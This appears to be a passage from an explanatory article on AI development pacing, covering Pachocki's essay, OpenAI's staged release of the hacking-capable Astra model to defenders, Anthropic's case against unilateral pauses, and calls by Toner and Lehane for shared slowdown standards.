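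Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in an essay that the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need for defences. He also wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls part of this reasoning circular because it offers more powerful AI as the answer to the dangers of powerful AI.

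Releasing a model in stages reduces the harm that a delay does to defenders. OpenAI first gave Astra's full hacking abilities to the US government and a small group of organisations that protect critical infrastructure. If criminals will get an equally capable model in 12 weeks, a four-week delay for everyone would use up a third of the time defenders have to prepare. A delay that exempted the main defenders would do much less harm. This works only if the company chooses the right defenders, and a small firm like the next Hugging Face may not be on the list.

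Anthropic argues more broadly in its policy that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research. This is a serious objection to a long pause by one company, but a weaker one to a delay of a few weeks. OpenAI's main models kept their usual spacing despite the Astra delay, and Astra was still the most capable model OpenAI had ever broadly released.

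Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that companies should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to, and that slowing down need not mean a fixed delay, Axios reported. Shared rules would make this easier because a company that waited would lose less to its rivals, and Lehane called for common standards on when development should slow or stop. Without such rules, Freedman expects the length of future slowdowns to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for companies to verify that their models are aligned.
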